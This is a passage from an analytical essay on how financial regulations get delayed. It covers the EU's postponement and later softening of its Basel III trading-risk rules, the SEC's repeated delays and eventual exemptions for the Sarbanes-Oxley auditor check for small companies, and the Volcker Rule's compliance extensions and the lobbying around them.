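Banks learned of both decisions months before the old start dates, but the decisions became final only when the EU published the acts in its Official Journal. It published the first on October 31, 2024, two months before the rules would otherwise have started. It published the second on September 19, 2025, a little over three months before the start, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation delaying application date of own funds requirements for market risk* (2025). Until each act was published, Parliament or the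 Council could in principle have forced banks to comply on the original date.

Unlike an ordinary postponement, the delay in Article 461a was part of the law from the start. Legislators limited its length and tied it to what other countries did. Banks therefore knew the latest possible start date, January 2027, as soon as the law entered into force. But they also knew that the Commission could soften the rules for three years after that, which it then set out to do.

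### The multiplier

On June 4, 2026, the European Commission adopted a third act. The Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* confirms that the FRTB starts on January 1, 2027, with relief for three years. Some press reports called this a three-year delay, but the Commission no longer had the power to postpone the start. For many banks, though, the relief will affect capital in much the same way as a delay.

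The main relief is an optional multiplier for banks whose requirements for trading risk would rise under the new rules. The bank divides its requirement under the old rules by its requirement under the new ones, then multiplies the new requirement by the result. If the old requirement is 100 and the new one is 130, the multiplier is about 0.77 and the bank needs 100. The bank repeats the calculation every three months, so its requirement tracks what it would be under the old rules for its current portfolio. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) likewise describes the multiplier as scaling the new requirement down to its previous level.

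The multiplier can offset an increase in a bank's capital requirement, but it doesn't offset a decrease. Suppose the new rules raise one bank's requirement from 100 to 130 and lower another's from 100 to 90. The multiplier brings the first bank back to 100, and the second stays at 90. Together they need 190, compared with 200 under the old rules and 220 under the new rules without the multiplier. If enough banks are like the second one, the EU could introduce a rule meant to strengthen banks and end up with less capital against trading risk than before.

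The act also loosens the calculation itself. A trading desk that fails the test of its model can keep using the model until the end of 2029, and supervisors will use the test results only for monitoring. Banks can treat a risk as modellable with as few as two observed prices, but they must then assume a longer time to sell, which raises the capital requirement. A further multiplier of 0.9 reduces the main part of the standard calculation for every bank that uses it.

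The Commission's reason for the lower price threshold shows how delaying a rule can create a reason to relax it. Banks need price data from outside firms to model more of their risks. Because large jurisdictions had put off the FRTB and few banks had adopted its models, these data services remained limited. Banks therefore had to treat more risks as impossible to model, which made the rule more expensive than regulators had planned. The Commission then cited the high cost as a reason to relax the rule.

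The FRTB will still make banks build and run new systems from 2027, even where it has no effect on their capital until 2030. Banks that use the multiplier must run both sets of calculations for as long as they want to keep it, and report both to supervisors. In an August 2026 paper, the EBA tells them to show that they qualify using figures for March 31, 2027. A bank that doesn't do this can't start using the multiplier later.

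The FRTB redraws the line between a bank's trading book and its other assets, which determines which capital rules apply to each position. On August 3, 2026, the EBA also advised national supervisors not to prioritise enforcing the new line until the end of 2029 or until the EU amends the law to clarify it, whichever comes first.

Parliament and the Council were still examining the act when the EBA wrote its paper. With an extension, the scrutiny period would last until early December. An objection would remove the relief without changing the start date, so banks would face the full FRTB on January 1, 2027. It is unusual for a political dispute to threaten banks with a stricter rule, since disputes over financial rules more often put the rule itself at risk.

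### How one delay became the next one's reason

Each jurisdiction could point to a real delay somewhere else:

1. The US proposed a rule in 2023 with a start date of July 2025, but by June 2024 it was clear neither when the rule would start nor what it would contain.
2. In July 2024 the Commission postponed the EU's trading rules to 2026, mainly because of the US.
3. In January 2025 the UK's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, moved its start date for the package from January 2026 to January 2027. It cited uncertainty about the American timetable.
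4. In June 2025 the Commission moved the EU's trading rules to 2027, citing delays by several major jurisdictions, which by then included the UK.
5. The UK kept January 2027 for the standard trading formulas but put off the rules for banks' own trading models until January 2028.
6. In March 2026 the US published a new proposal that had no start date and departed from the FRTB in several ways.
7. In June 2026 the Commission cited the American departures, and continuing uncertainty in the US and UK, as reasons for the multiplier.

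The US delays came from domestic opposition and a change of government, not from delays abroad. But US agencies did use foreign practice to argue for lower requirements. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the agencies noted that foreign banks under the Basel standards use lower average risk weights than the largest US banks for several kinds of lending. Cutting the American weights would bring them closer to those of foreign competitors. At the same time, European officials were citing American leniency on trading.

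Individual provisions spread in the same way. The US proposed a three-year period in which banks would face no automatic capital penalty if a trading desk failed the model test. The EU's act gives its banks the same three years, partly because other jurisdictions had made the test non-binding. Canada, which had applied the package early, later stopped raising its output floor because other countries were behind.

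Waiting can spread even among regulators who all want the rule. Suppose a jurisdiction values the outcome at 3 if it and its main rival both start, 2 if it waits while the rival starts, 1 if both wait, and 0 if it starts alone. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the rival will start on time. Starting is worth 3 × *p* on average and waiting is worth 1 + *p*, so starting is better only if *p* is above 50%. A large country that announces no date can therefore keep the others waiting, even though each would start if it expected others to start too.

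The result changes if a jurisdiction gains by being the only lenient one. If waiting while the rival starts is worth 4, because the waiting jurisdiction's banks win business from stricter competitors, then waiting is worth one more than starting, whatever the rival does. In that case even a firm American date wouldn't persuade the others to begin. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the EU commissioner for financial services, had this danger in mind in June 2025 when she announced the second postponement and said that the EU would not join a "race-to-the-bottom".

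### How good is the level-playing-field argument?

The argument is strongest for trading. A company that wants an interest-rate swap can compare prices from banks in Paris, London and New York. If the swap ties up 13 of capital at the French bank but 10 at the American one, and shareholders at both expect a 10% return, the French bank has to earn 1.3 on the swap and the American bank only 1. The customer may well choose the American bank. The risk then moves to a bank that holds less capital against it, and European banks can still suffer if that bank fails.

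The EU also used the argument fairly narrowly, postponing the trading rules but applying the other Basel III standards from January 2025. Mortgages and small-business loans are harder to obtain from another continent, so foreign delay gives much less reason to postpone the rules for them.

Supervisors have been less willing to accept departures from the standard. In 2022, leaders of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the EBA jointly urged EU lawmakers to keep to the agreed package, worried that banks would otherwise hold too little capital against some of their risks. They were writing about the whole package, before the trading rules were postponed, but their objection applies to the postponements too. A European bank's trading portfolio is no less risky because American banks hold similar ones. The FRTB was supposed to correct a weakness that regulators had known about since 2008, and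 that weakness remains while the old requirements are in force.

The multiplier's benchmark is also a problem. If the aim is to match foreign competitors, the natural target is the capital they need for the same trades, but the multiplier returns each bank to its own old requirement, whatever banks in New York or London have to hold. The two targets may be close for now, because Fed staff expect American requirements for trading risk to change little once the stress-test changes are included. But the US rule isn't final, and the UK plans to apply the standard trading formulas from January 2027. A British bank whose requirement rises that month could be at a disadvantage against a French bank that uses the multiplier, which would give the UK the same complaint about the EU that the EU has had about the US.

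The relief expires on December 31, 2029. The Commission has used the full three years that Article 461a allows, so legislators would have to change the law to grant more relief. The Commission has said that it will reassess the next steps in a report on the competitiveness of EU banks, because differences between countries may prove permanent. Banks deciding whether to invest in FRTB models therefore have to guess whether the full requirements will arrive in 2030. The EBA has suspended its plans to compare the new models across banks until it is clear how many banks will adopt them.

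## Sarbanes-Oxley auditor checks for small companies: repeated delay, then exemption

Most Basel III rules have taken effect for banks in some form, but an American accounting rule from 2002 has never applied to most public companies, even though Congress wrote it to cover all of them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates publicly traded companies, postponed the rule for small companies six times, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. Congress and the SEC have since exempted some larger companies too, and a 2026 proposal would extend the exemption to about 81% of public companies.

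### Managers' assessment and the auditor's check

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures that help a company keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. For example, a company might have one employee approve payments and another record them.

Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls and give its own opinion. Managers can't call the controls effective if there is a "material weakness", meaning a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a significant error in the accounts. Auditors also look at controls in an ordinary audit, but GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) explains that section 404(b) requires them to test controls they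 would not ordinarily test.

The SEC applied both duties first to companies with at least $75 million of "public float", the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. These companies had to comply for financial years ending on or after November 15, 2004, five months later than the SEC had first required. They made up more than 95% of the value of the US stock market, according to the SEC (2008). The SEC could therefore postpone the rule for small companies while still covering most of the money invested, and it used this argument to justify the delay.

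### Six postponements

The SEC first proposed that all public companies comply from September 2003. After public comments, its final rule gave small companies until April 15, 2005. The SEC then moved their compliance date six times. Each date in the table applies to financial years ending on or after that day, so companies would have filed their first reports some months later.

| Decision | Managers' assessment | Auditor's check | Main reasons the SEC gave |
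|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | July 15, 2005 | July 15, 2005 | Companies needed time and resources, and auditors had a new standard to learn |
| March 2005 | July 15, 2006 | July 15, 2006 | A task force was writing guidance for small companies, and an advisory committee was about to study the rules |
| September 2005 | July 15, 2007 | July 15, 2007 | The guidance was late, the committee wanted a postponement, and companies would soon spend heavily on preparation |
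| December 2006 | December 15, 2007 | December 15, 2008 | Regulators were revising the auditing standard, and managers could concentrate on their own assessment first |
| June 2008 | No change | December 15, 2009 | SEC staff were studying costs and benefits |
| October 2009 | No change | June 15, 2010 | The study came out close to the deadline, and many companies might not have prepared |

Small companies had opposed the rule from the start, and the head of the American Stock Exchange called it a curse for them in the *Wall Street Journal*. Their complaint about cost was reasonable. An SEC study found that, relative to assets, compliance cost companies with a public float of $50 million to $150 million five to seven times as much as those above $700 million, according to Faegre Drinker's *SEC Again Extends Sarbanes-Oxley 404(b) Deadline for Smaller Reporting Companies* (2009). Larger companies'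 costs had also jumped in their first year. The SEC (2008) hoped that starting the auditor's check a year after the managers' assessment would spread this jump over two years.

The SEC gave small companies mixed signals about whether to prepare. In March 2005, its *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* warned them not to treat the postponement as a reason to slow down. Six months later, a second release with the same title postponed the rule again, partly to spare them the cost of preparing. It cited a community bank that had already spent about $50,000 and 160 staff hours on the act and expected to spend another 1,600 hours on internal controls. Companies that had followed the March advice had spent money earlier than they needed to. In the simple model of preparation above, experiences like this make a firm more likely to wait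 next time.

In December 2006 the SEC (2006) separated the deadlines for the two duties, setting a later date for the auditor's check than for the managers' assessment. It also said it would consider postponing the check again once regulators had revised the auditing standard, as it recalled in 2008. That made the new date less credible from the start.

By October 2009 the SEC was worried that many small companies had not prepared because they were waiting for its study. The SEC's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2009) argued that enforcing the December date would make them and their auditors plan in a hurry, at a higher cost. Earlier postponements had therefore helped cause the lack of preparation that the SEC used to justify another one.

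Some companies did act early. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) counted 435 small companies that voluntarily obtained the auditor's check in 2009, 70% more than in 2008. Even in the peak year, only 6.9% of small companies did so. The share preparing was probably higher, because a company can prepare without paying for a full check.

Before the SEC postponed the requirement in June 2008, its staff had said there would be no more delays, according to Foley's *SEC Approves Another One-Year Extension for Smaller Companies* (2008). In October 2009 the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, promised "no further Commission extensions", according to the Journal of Accountancy. Posner, in *SEC extends SOX 404(b) compliance date—again—for non-accelerated filers* (2009), found the warning familiar but thought the SEC would keep to it this time unless Congress intervened. A bill to exempt small businesses had reached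 the House that month. The SEC kept Schapiro's promise, but only because Congress ended the requirement before the SEC had to enforce it.

### Staying below $75 million

Companies could also avoid the auditor's check by staying small. The SEC measured public float on one day a year, the last business day of a company's second quarter. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) examined whether companies tried to keep their public float below the $75 million threshold.

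In an April 2008 draft, Gao and colleagues compared small companies with slightly larger ones that already had to comply, all with a market value of $150 million or less. The larger companies had little reason to shrink below $75 million, because until December 2005 they could escape the requirement only if their revenue and public float both stayed under $25 million for two years. Gao and colleagues then examined how the difference between the two groups changed from 1999–2001, before the act, to 2003–2005. Their sample contained 6,946 observations, each covering one company for one year.

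After the act, small companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to stay below $75 million of public float, relative to the larger companies. Those with at least $45 million were most at risk of crossing that line. Compared with smaller companies that also had the postponement, they reduced investment by 3.3% of total assets, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4%, and became 3.2 percentage points more likely to pay cash to shareholders.

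Some companies seem to have tried to hold down their share price just before the measuring day. In the second quarter, small companies became 5.4 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to report a rise in earnings, and bad news made up a larger share of their announcements. The bad-news result is less certain because it comes from only 175 observations.

At this stage the SEC had only postponed the rule for small companies. A company has some reason to give up investment for a delay of a year or two, but it has more reason if it hopes never to have to comply. Gao and colleagues argue that the first postponement raised hopes of an eventual exemption. They also cite two studies in which small companies' share prices rose when the SEC announced postponements. Investors may have valued the extra time, the chance of an exemption or both.

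The published version of the study found no evidence that managers wanted to avoid the check because better controls would limit what they could take from the company. That makes it more likely that managers thought compliance would cost shareholders more than it benefited them, although it doesn't show that exempting small companies was good for investors as a whole.

### The exemption spreads

On July 21, 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of public float from the auditor's check. GAO estimated that the exemption covered about 5,500 companies, or 61% of all public companies. It came about two months before any small company had to file an auditor's opinion. The first small companies due to comply had financial years ending in the second half of June, and they had 90 days to file their annual reports.

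Congress defined the exempt companies by the SEC's filing categories rather than by a dollar amount, so the SEC can widen the exemption by redefining a category, without a new law.

The act also required the SEC to study how to reduce the burden on companies with $75 million to $250 million of public float, which had been complying since 2004. In 2011 SEC staff reported that costs had fallen significantly after regulators introduced a simpler auditing standard in 2007, and they recommended no change to the rule's scope. But a year later, Congress exempted "emerging growth companies" for up to five years after they list their shares. The category now covers companies that have annual revenue below $1.235 billion and meet some other conditions.

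In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue and less than $700 million of public float from the auditor check. This helped biotechnology companies in particular, because investors may value them highly years before they have much revenue. Unlike the 2010 exemption, it also covered companies that had already been paying for the check.

In May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed raising the threshold to $2 billion. Companies below it would account for about 81% of those that report to the SEC but 6.5% of the market's total public float. The SEC puts the newly exempt group at 26.7%, which fits its other figures if it means a share of all reporting companies. The comment period closed on July 20, 2026, and the changes are still proposals.

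Every newly listed company would also have at least five years before the auditor's check could apply, even if it was worth hundreds of billions of dollars when it listed. The SEC asked for comments on whether the largest new companies should start sooner.

The SEC argues that lighter rules would encourage more companies to list and stay listed. The number of companies filing its domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024, and the SEC cites studies that identify regulatory costs as one cause. But GAO reviewed the 2012 exemptions and found their effect on the number of new listings unclear.

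The SEC also says that a $2 billion threshold would restore the coverage that its $700 million threshold provided in 2005, when companies above $700 million held nearly 95% of total public float. This is a weak argument for dropping the auditor's check, because the threshold for that check was $75 million. According to the SEC, raising the $700 million threshold in step with the S&P 500 index would bring it to $3.85 billion, 5.5 times as much. The same adjustment would raise $75 million to only about $410 million.

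Under the proposal, a company would find it harder to avoid the check by briefly pushing down its share price, because the SEC would use an average price over ten trading days and change the company's category only after two consecutive years across the threshold. A company could still hold back its growth for longer to avoid the check, as some did near $75 million.

### Why the managers' assessment survived

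Small companies began publishing their managers' assessments for financial years ending on or after December 15, 2007, two years and eight months after the original date. The later exemptions did not remove this duty, and the 2026 proposal would keep it for companies of every size.

Having managers assess controls without an auditor's check costs less and still gives investors some information. But the SEC recognised in 2009 that without the check, managers might wrongly conclude that their controls worked or assess them less carefully. While the auditor's check was on hold, the SEC also treated small companies' assessments as "furnished" rather than "filed", which protected the companies from one kind of liability for misleading statements.

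Separating the two duties in 2006 made sense because managers could learn to assess their controls before paying an auditor to test them. It also made the 2010 exemption easier to grant, because Congress could remove the expensive duty and still require small companies to report on their controls each year. Larger companies met both duties a few months late, while small companies met section 404(a) late and were exempted from section 404(b).

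### What the exemptions saved and what they cost

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. The paper compared these savings with the harm from companies that wrongly reported that their internal controls were effective. These companies' failure to fix the problems lowered their operating performance by an estimated $719 million, and their failure to disclose the problems delayed a $935 million fall in their market value.

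Adding the two costs together would be misleading, because much of the $935 million may be a transfer between investors. While a share price stays too high, people who buy the shares lose money, but people who sell them gain. The $719 million is a more direct loss and is almost twice the savings by itself. However, the savings include only audit fees, not the time that managers and staff would have spent with auditors. Shareholders of all the exempt companies shared the savings, while the losses fell on shareholders of the companies that misreported.

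GAO tracked audit fees at companies that lost their exemption as they grew. In a sample of 98 companies, the median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. It had risen by $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies paid auditors to look at their controls early. It rose by $47,000 the year after.

GAO also examined 100 companies that had corrected their published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 non-exempt companies (59%). GAO warns that neither this sample nor its sample of fees can represent public companies in general. This sample also can't show whether exempt companies make more errors, because every company in it had made corrections.

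Broader figures on corrections are mixed. From 2005 to 2011, small companies made up 60% of all the companies GAO counted and almost 64% of those that corrected their accounts. The SEC later found that from 2014 to 2016 an average of 2.5% of small companies made significant corrections each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that had to have the auditor's check. The rate for emerging growth companies, which Congress exempted in 2012, was 4%, but they tend to be younger, which might explain their higher rate even without the exemption. Correction rates also reflect only the errors that somebody finds, and without the auditor's check, more errors could go undiscovered.

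*Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, last revised 2024) compared companies on either side of the $100 million revenue line before and after the 2020 exemption. It found no evidence that exempt companies had more material weaknesses, misstatements or unusual accounting adjustments than companies just over the line. Exempt companies rarely paid for the auditor check voluntarily, which suggests that most didn't think it was worth the money.

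The two academic studies may both be right, because they examined different companies. Many of the companies the SEC exempted in 2020 had already built controls and had an auditor test them, but most of the small companies in the earlier period had never done this. Controls could also deteriorate slowly after the auditor's check ends. A company without that check may report fewer weaknesses because nobody outside is looking for them. The results for misstatements and accounting adjustments are therefore stronger evidence than the result for weaknesses.

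The auditor check misses many problems. A 2023 study described by GAO looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned of ineffective controls at only 34% of them during the period of the errors or the year before.

### Did the delays cause the exemption?

The timing of the last postponement suggests that delay mattered. Under the December 2009 date, a small company whose financial year matched the calendar year would have had to file its first auditor's opinion by the end of March 2010. The SEC postponed the requirement by six months, so these companies had not started the checks when Congress passed the exemption that July. If the SEC had kept the December date, many small companies would already have paid the high first-year costs, and Congress would have had some evidence of how the check worked for them.

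Companies with $75 million to $250 million of public float provide a rough comparison. They had also complained about costs, but they had been complying for more than five years when Congress exempted the smaller companies. Congress instead ordered a study of the larger ones, which recommended keeping the check. Having already complied may have weakened their case for an exemption. But the check also cost them less relative to their size, which could explain the different treatment even if the delays had no effect.

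The auditor check's high relative cost for small companies may have caused both the postponements and the exemption. Small companies opposed the check before the first postponement, and Congress might have exempted them even if the SEC had enforced its original date. The 2020 exemption shows that companies can win relief from the check after years of compliance.

The early postponements also had some value because they gave regulators time to learn from larger companies and write the cheaper auditing standard of 2007. Small companies would therefore have faced lower costs than the first companies to comply, which should have weakened the case for an exemption if cost had been the only obstacle. By October 2009 the SEC considered all the preparatory work complete, so Congress was deciding whether small companies should have to pay for the check at all, rather than whether they needed more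 time.

The delays probably made the exemption easier to pass, but the evidence that they caused it is weak. No comparable group of small companies had to start the checks on time, so we can't directly tell whether Congress would have exempted them without the delays.

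## The Volcker Rule: lobbying over the text and seven years to comply

The SEC could keep postponing section 404(b), the auditor's check for small companies, because Congress had not limited the delays. Congress did limit delays to the Volcker Rule, another part of the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule bars banks from trading for their own profit and from owning large stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds. The Federal Reserve could extend the general deadline by one year at a time, up to three times. It used all three extensions, so banks had until July 2017, seven years after the act, to give up their older fund stakes. They could apply for up to five more years for stakes that were hard to sell.

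### What the rule bans

In proprietary trading, a bank bets its own money on the prices of shares, bonds or derivatives. It can make similar bets indirectly by investing in a hedge fund or private equity fund. In 2009 a group of finance experts that included Paul Volcker, a former Fed chairman, recommended restricting both activities at large banks, citing high risks and conflicts of interest. The Obama administration resisted the idea until January 2010, when public anger about bailouts and bankers' bonuses was growing.

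Congress wrote several exceptions into the ban. A bank may still trade to hedge its risks or to "make a market", which means standing ready to buy from customers and sell to them. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell $10 million of bonds on a day when nobody else wants them. A market-making bank buys the bonds and sells them a few days later for slightly more. A proprietary trader who expects the price to rise might make the same two trades. Krawiec (2013) points out in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* that the two differ mainly in motive. Regulators therefore had to decide what would count as evidence of motive.

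The limits on funds are easier to measure. After a fund's first year, a bank may own no more than 3% of it, and its stakes in all such funds may not total more than 3% of its Tier 1 capital. A bank with $100 billion of Tier 1 capital can keep up to $3 billion in these funds. Senator Scott Brown reportedly secured this allowance to protect State Street, a financial firm in Massachusetts, before casting the last vote needed to pass the Dodd-Frank Act.

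### Three extensions, and who could use them

The act gave five agencies about 15 months to study the ban and write the rule. They had only a proposal by October 2011 and adopted the final rule in December 2013, more than two years late. The ban took effect in July 2012, before the rule was final, and the act gave banks two more years to comply. If the Fed had kept the July 2014 deadline, banks would have had about seven months to work with the final text.

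The Fed instead moved the deadline for all banned activities to July 2015. In December 2014 it gave banks another year for older fund stakes and said it would later add the last year the law allowed. It formally granted that year in July 2016 (Federal Reserve, 2016).

| Activity | First deadline | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary trading | July 2014 | July 2015 |
| Fund stakes acquired after December 31, 2013 | July 2014 | July 2015 |
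| Fund stakes acquired by December 31, 2013 | July 2014 | July 2017 |
| Stakes in illiquid funds that a bank had a contract to support by May 1, 2010 | July 2014 | Up to July 2022, if the Fed approved |

From July 2015 the rule therefore covered new fund stakes but not old ones. A bank can comply for new stakes by not buying them, but it may have to sell old ones at a loss. Kaplow prefers legacy exemptions to delay because of this same distinction. The Volcker Rule's exemption for old stakes was temporary, which limited how long the old risks could continue.

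The cutoff for old stakes was generous. A bank that invested in a fund in 2012, two years after Congress passed the ban, still had until July 2017 to leave it. Even investments made in the three weeks between the final rule and the end of 2013 counted as old. Congress set a tighter cutoff of May 1, 2010 for illiquid funds. Because that was almost three months before the act became law, banks could not rush into long commitments to qualify for the extra five years.

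The cap on extensions worked in that the Fed had no general power to go further. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, told clients in 2016 to treat July 2017 as a hard deadline. But a cap only sets the latest date firms may face and gives a regulator no reason to choose an earlier one. The Fed announced in 2014 that it would use the last extension, well before it could know how many stakes banks would still hold in 2016, so firms could expect the maximum delay. The European Commission likewise used the full two years it had for postponing the EU's trading rules.

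### Who lobbied the agencies

Before the agencies proposed a rule, a council of financial regulators asked the public how to apply the ban and received about 8,000 letters. Krawiec, a law professor, analysed them and found that 7,316, or 91%, used the same form letter, supplied by a group of public interest organisations. Private individuals wrote another 515 letters in their own words. These averaged 86 words and mostly expressed anger at banks, without suggesting how to define a market maker or a hedge fund. The longest letter, from the banks' trade association SIFMA, was 19,500 words long.

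Krawiec also used the agencies' logs of meetings between July 2010 and October 2011. Agencies don't normally have to disclose such early contacts, but after Dodd-Frank they began publishing them.

| Who met the agencies about the Volcker Rule | Meetings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and other financial institutions | 351 | 78% |
| Law firms representing the industry | 35 | 8% |
| Trade associations, lobbyists and policy advisers | 32 | 7% |
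| Public interest, labour, research and advocacy groups | 19 | 4% |
| Volcker, the rule's two Senate sponsors and their staffs | 12 | 3% |

The industry accounted for 93% of the total. JPMorgan alone had 27 meetings, almost as many as the 31 in the last two rows combined. These figures overstate the number of separate conversations because they count a shared meeting once for each organisation present. For example, four labour organisations that attended one SEC meeting together count as four meetings. The advocacy groups nearly always met officials jointly like this, while Goldman Sachs's chief executive met the SEC's chair without other firms present.

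Hedge funds asked for a narrow rule and a later start. The ban would remove banks as competitors, but banks also invested in hedge funds, and the funds worried about losing that money. Large institutional investors, whom the rule's sponsors had hoped to protect from conflicts of interest, hardly took part in the lobbying.

The imbalance continued after the proposal. The Sunlight Foundation's *What the banks' three-year war on Dodd-Frank looks like* (2013) found that regulators met the biggest banks 14 times as often as they met consumer and reform groups over Dodd-Frank's first three years. Supporters of a strict rule again relied on the number of comments. The advocacy group Public Citizen organised over 15,700 of the more than 17,000 comments regulators received on the 2011 proposal, according to Claypool and Naylor's *In record numbers, public citizens call for strong Volcker Rule*.

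Much of this activity does not appear in official lobbying records. US disclosure law exempts comment letters and several other ways of taking part in agency proceedings, so lawyers can do this work without registering as lobbyists (LSE, 2024).

### Did lobbying change the rule?

Krawiec measured how hard each side tried to influence the rule, which doesn't show who succeeded. *Lobbying with Lawyers* (Libgober and Carpenter, 2018) used share prices to look for evidence of success. If a final rule is better for a bank than investors expected, the bank's shares should rise when the Fed announces it. The study compared each share's price change after an announcement with its price changes at the same time of day on up to 200 earlier trading days. An ordinary change would rank around the 50th percentile.

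Libgober and Carpenter found that, across the Fed's Dodd-Frank rules, financial firms that had commented ranked five to seven percentiles higher after final rules than those that had not. For their estimate, mentioned earlier, that commenting was worth billions of dollars to banks, they assumed that comments caused the whole difference, which they warn may be wrong. Firms that comment may be the ones that would have gained anyway, or they may have won their concessions in private meetings before the proposal.

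The 2011 proposal for the Volcker Rule had an Appendix B, which listed signs that a trade was real market making, such as whether the bank earned its money from customers' fees or from price changes. Some of its tests presumed that a trade broke the ban on proprietary trading unless the bank could show otherwise. Goldman Sachs objected to such presumptions, and Morgan Stanley asked the agencies to delete the appendix. The final rule left it out and required fewer measurements of trading.

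In the hour after the agencies announced the final rule, the 30 commenting firms had returns at the 55th percentile on average. Firms whose comments the agencies cited in the section on market making were at the 64th. That fits with investors valuing the changes to this section, but with so few firms, the gap between the cited firms and the other commenters could be chance.

Early meetings may have mattered too. After the 2011 proposal, a firm's return ranked about two percentiles higher for each meeting it had held with the agencies, and Goldman's return was at the top of its range. The exact relationship is somewhat uncertain because the study uses Krawiec's data but lists 27 meetings for Goldman, while Krawiec reports 22 for Goldman and 27 for JPMorgan.

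A later study strengthens the case for meetings but weakens the case for comments. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, compared firms that lobbied the Fed with their most similar competitors that did not. Firms that met officials before a proposal still did better than these competitors, but firms that commented did only about as well as theirs. Some of the apparent benefit of commenting in the 2018 study may therefore come from the kind of firm that comments. Libgober suggests that meetings work better because they reach senior officials before the agency has committed itself to a draft. But firms choose whether to ask for a meeting, so this study can't prove cause and effect either.

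*Presence and influence in lobbying* (Ban and You, 2019) measures influence by checking which of more than 2,900 organisations that lobbied on Dodd-Frank the SEC cited in its final rules. Organisations that had met the SEC or hired its former employees were much more likely to be cited. A citation shows that the SEC noticed an argument, but it may have cited the argument to reject it.

*Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) used a similar measure for the 260,000 Dodd-Frank comments mentioned earlier, looking for wording from each comment in the explanation that an agency publishes with its final rule. Wealthier organisations were more successful, apparently largely because their comments contained more legal and technical detail. Campaign donations explained little of the difference. The paper also cites a 2020 study by Steven Rashin, which examined thousands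 of comments on SEC rules and found no link between an organisation's resources and its ability to win changes.

These studies show clearly that banks had far more contact with regulators than their opponents did. The evidence that this contact changed the rules is weaker, though the agencies did remove Appendix B, as large banks had asked.

### Asking for time and asking for different content

Many firms asked agencies to delay all or part of a Dodd-Frank rule, or to delay applying it to certain firms. Rushing to comply can be expensive, and Libgober points out that a practice the rule will eventually ban may still be very profitable in the meantime. A firm may also hope that a friendlier Congress will repeal the rule before it takes effect. Firms often asked for longer comment periods too, and Libgober suspects that these requests were sometimes a way to stall. The agencies extended the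 comment period on the Volcker proposal by a month.

Some firms that asked for more time had a real problem with the deadline. In January 2012 the American Bankers Association told the Fed that some small banks had been surprised to learn that the rule might cover them and could not comply by that July. A delay would have helped these banks even without changes to the rule, though Congress later exempted many of them.

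The largest banks wanted time partly so that they could influence the rule's content. Goldman asked the agencies to develop the rule through an "iterative process" over the years before the deadline. Morgan Stanley asked the agencies to replace Appendix B with guidance, which the agencies would write during the same period. A bank with enough staff for frequent meetings would be well placed to influence such guidance, and few outsiders would see it happen.

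None of these studies measures the value of delay separately. In December 2013, the agencies softened the text of the Volcker Rule and the Fed extended the deadline by a year. Law firms' summaries listed both among the main changes. The extra year applied to every bank, but it helped banks with a lot of trading to protect the most. Such banks also increased their lobbying more as Dodd-Frank approached, according to *Banks' Lobbying Determinants*. Some of the gains investors expected for commenting firms could therefore have come from the delay instead of the new text.

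Under the act, banks could get at most three extra years for ordinary fund stakes unless Congress passed a new law. The act set no comparable limit on how the agencies defined market making or a trading account, so large banks had good reason to put most of their lobbying effort into the rule's text.

### Trading desks closed early

Several banks closed their separate proprietary trading desks, or announced that they would, before the agencies had proposed a rule. The regulators' council noted this in its January 2011 study. Closing the desks cost the banks fairly little, because they had brought in only about 3% of revenue. Banks could also be confident that any version of the rule would ban them. In the simple model of preparation above, this part of the rule was highly credible and banks had little to gain by waiting.

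A bank that closes a desk can still make similar bets elsewhere. Its market makers can hold more bonds than their customers need, in the hope that prices will rise. *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*, a 2018 study by the economists Jussi Keppo and Josef Korte, compared banks that had large trading businesses before the law with other banks. The more affected banks shrank their trading more, and they did so before they had to comply. Outsiders could easily see that change, but the study found no fall in the overall risk these banks took, which the rule was meant to reduce.

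### Fund stakes sold slowly

Banks took much longer to leave their funds, and some did so by selling or spinning off whole businesses. Citigroup sold its venture capital unit, Citi Venture Capital International, in September 2013, and JPMorgan spun off its private equity business, One Equity Partners, in January 2015, according to Private Funds CFO's *Volcker fatigue*.

Goldman had the most left to sell. By June 2016 it had cut its affected holdings by more than half since mid-2013, but it still held $7 billion, according to Fortune's *Wall Street Asks Fed for 5 More Years to Comply With Volcker* (2016). Morgan Stanley held about $3.2 billion and JPMorgan about $1 billion. A cut of exactly half would have been $7 billion over three years, or about $2.3 billion a year. At that pace Goldman would still have held around $4.5 billion at the July 2017 deadline.

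In March 2016 Goldman said it expected to sell most of these stakes by the deadline. It dropped the statement from its next quarterly filing. By August it was among the banks asking the Fed, partly through SIFMA, to give them up to five more years for illiquid funds.

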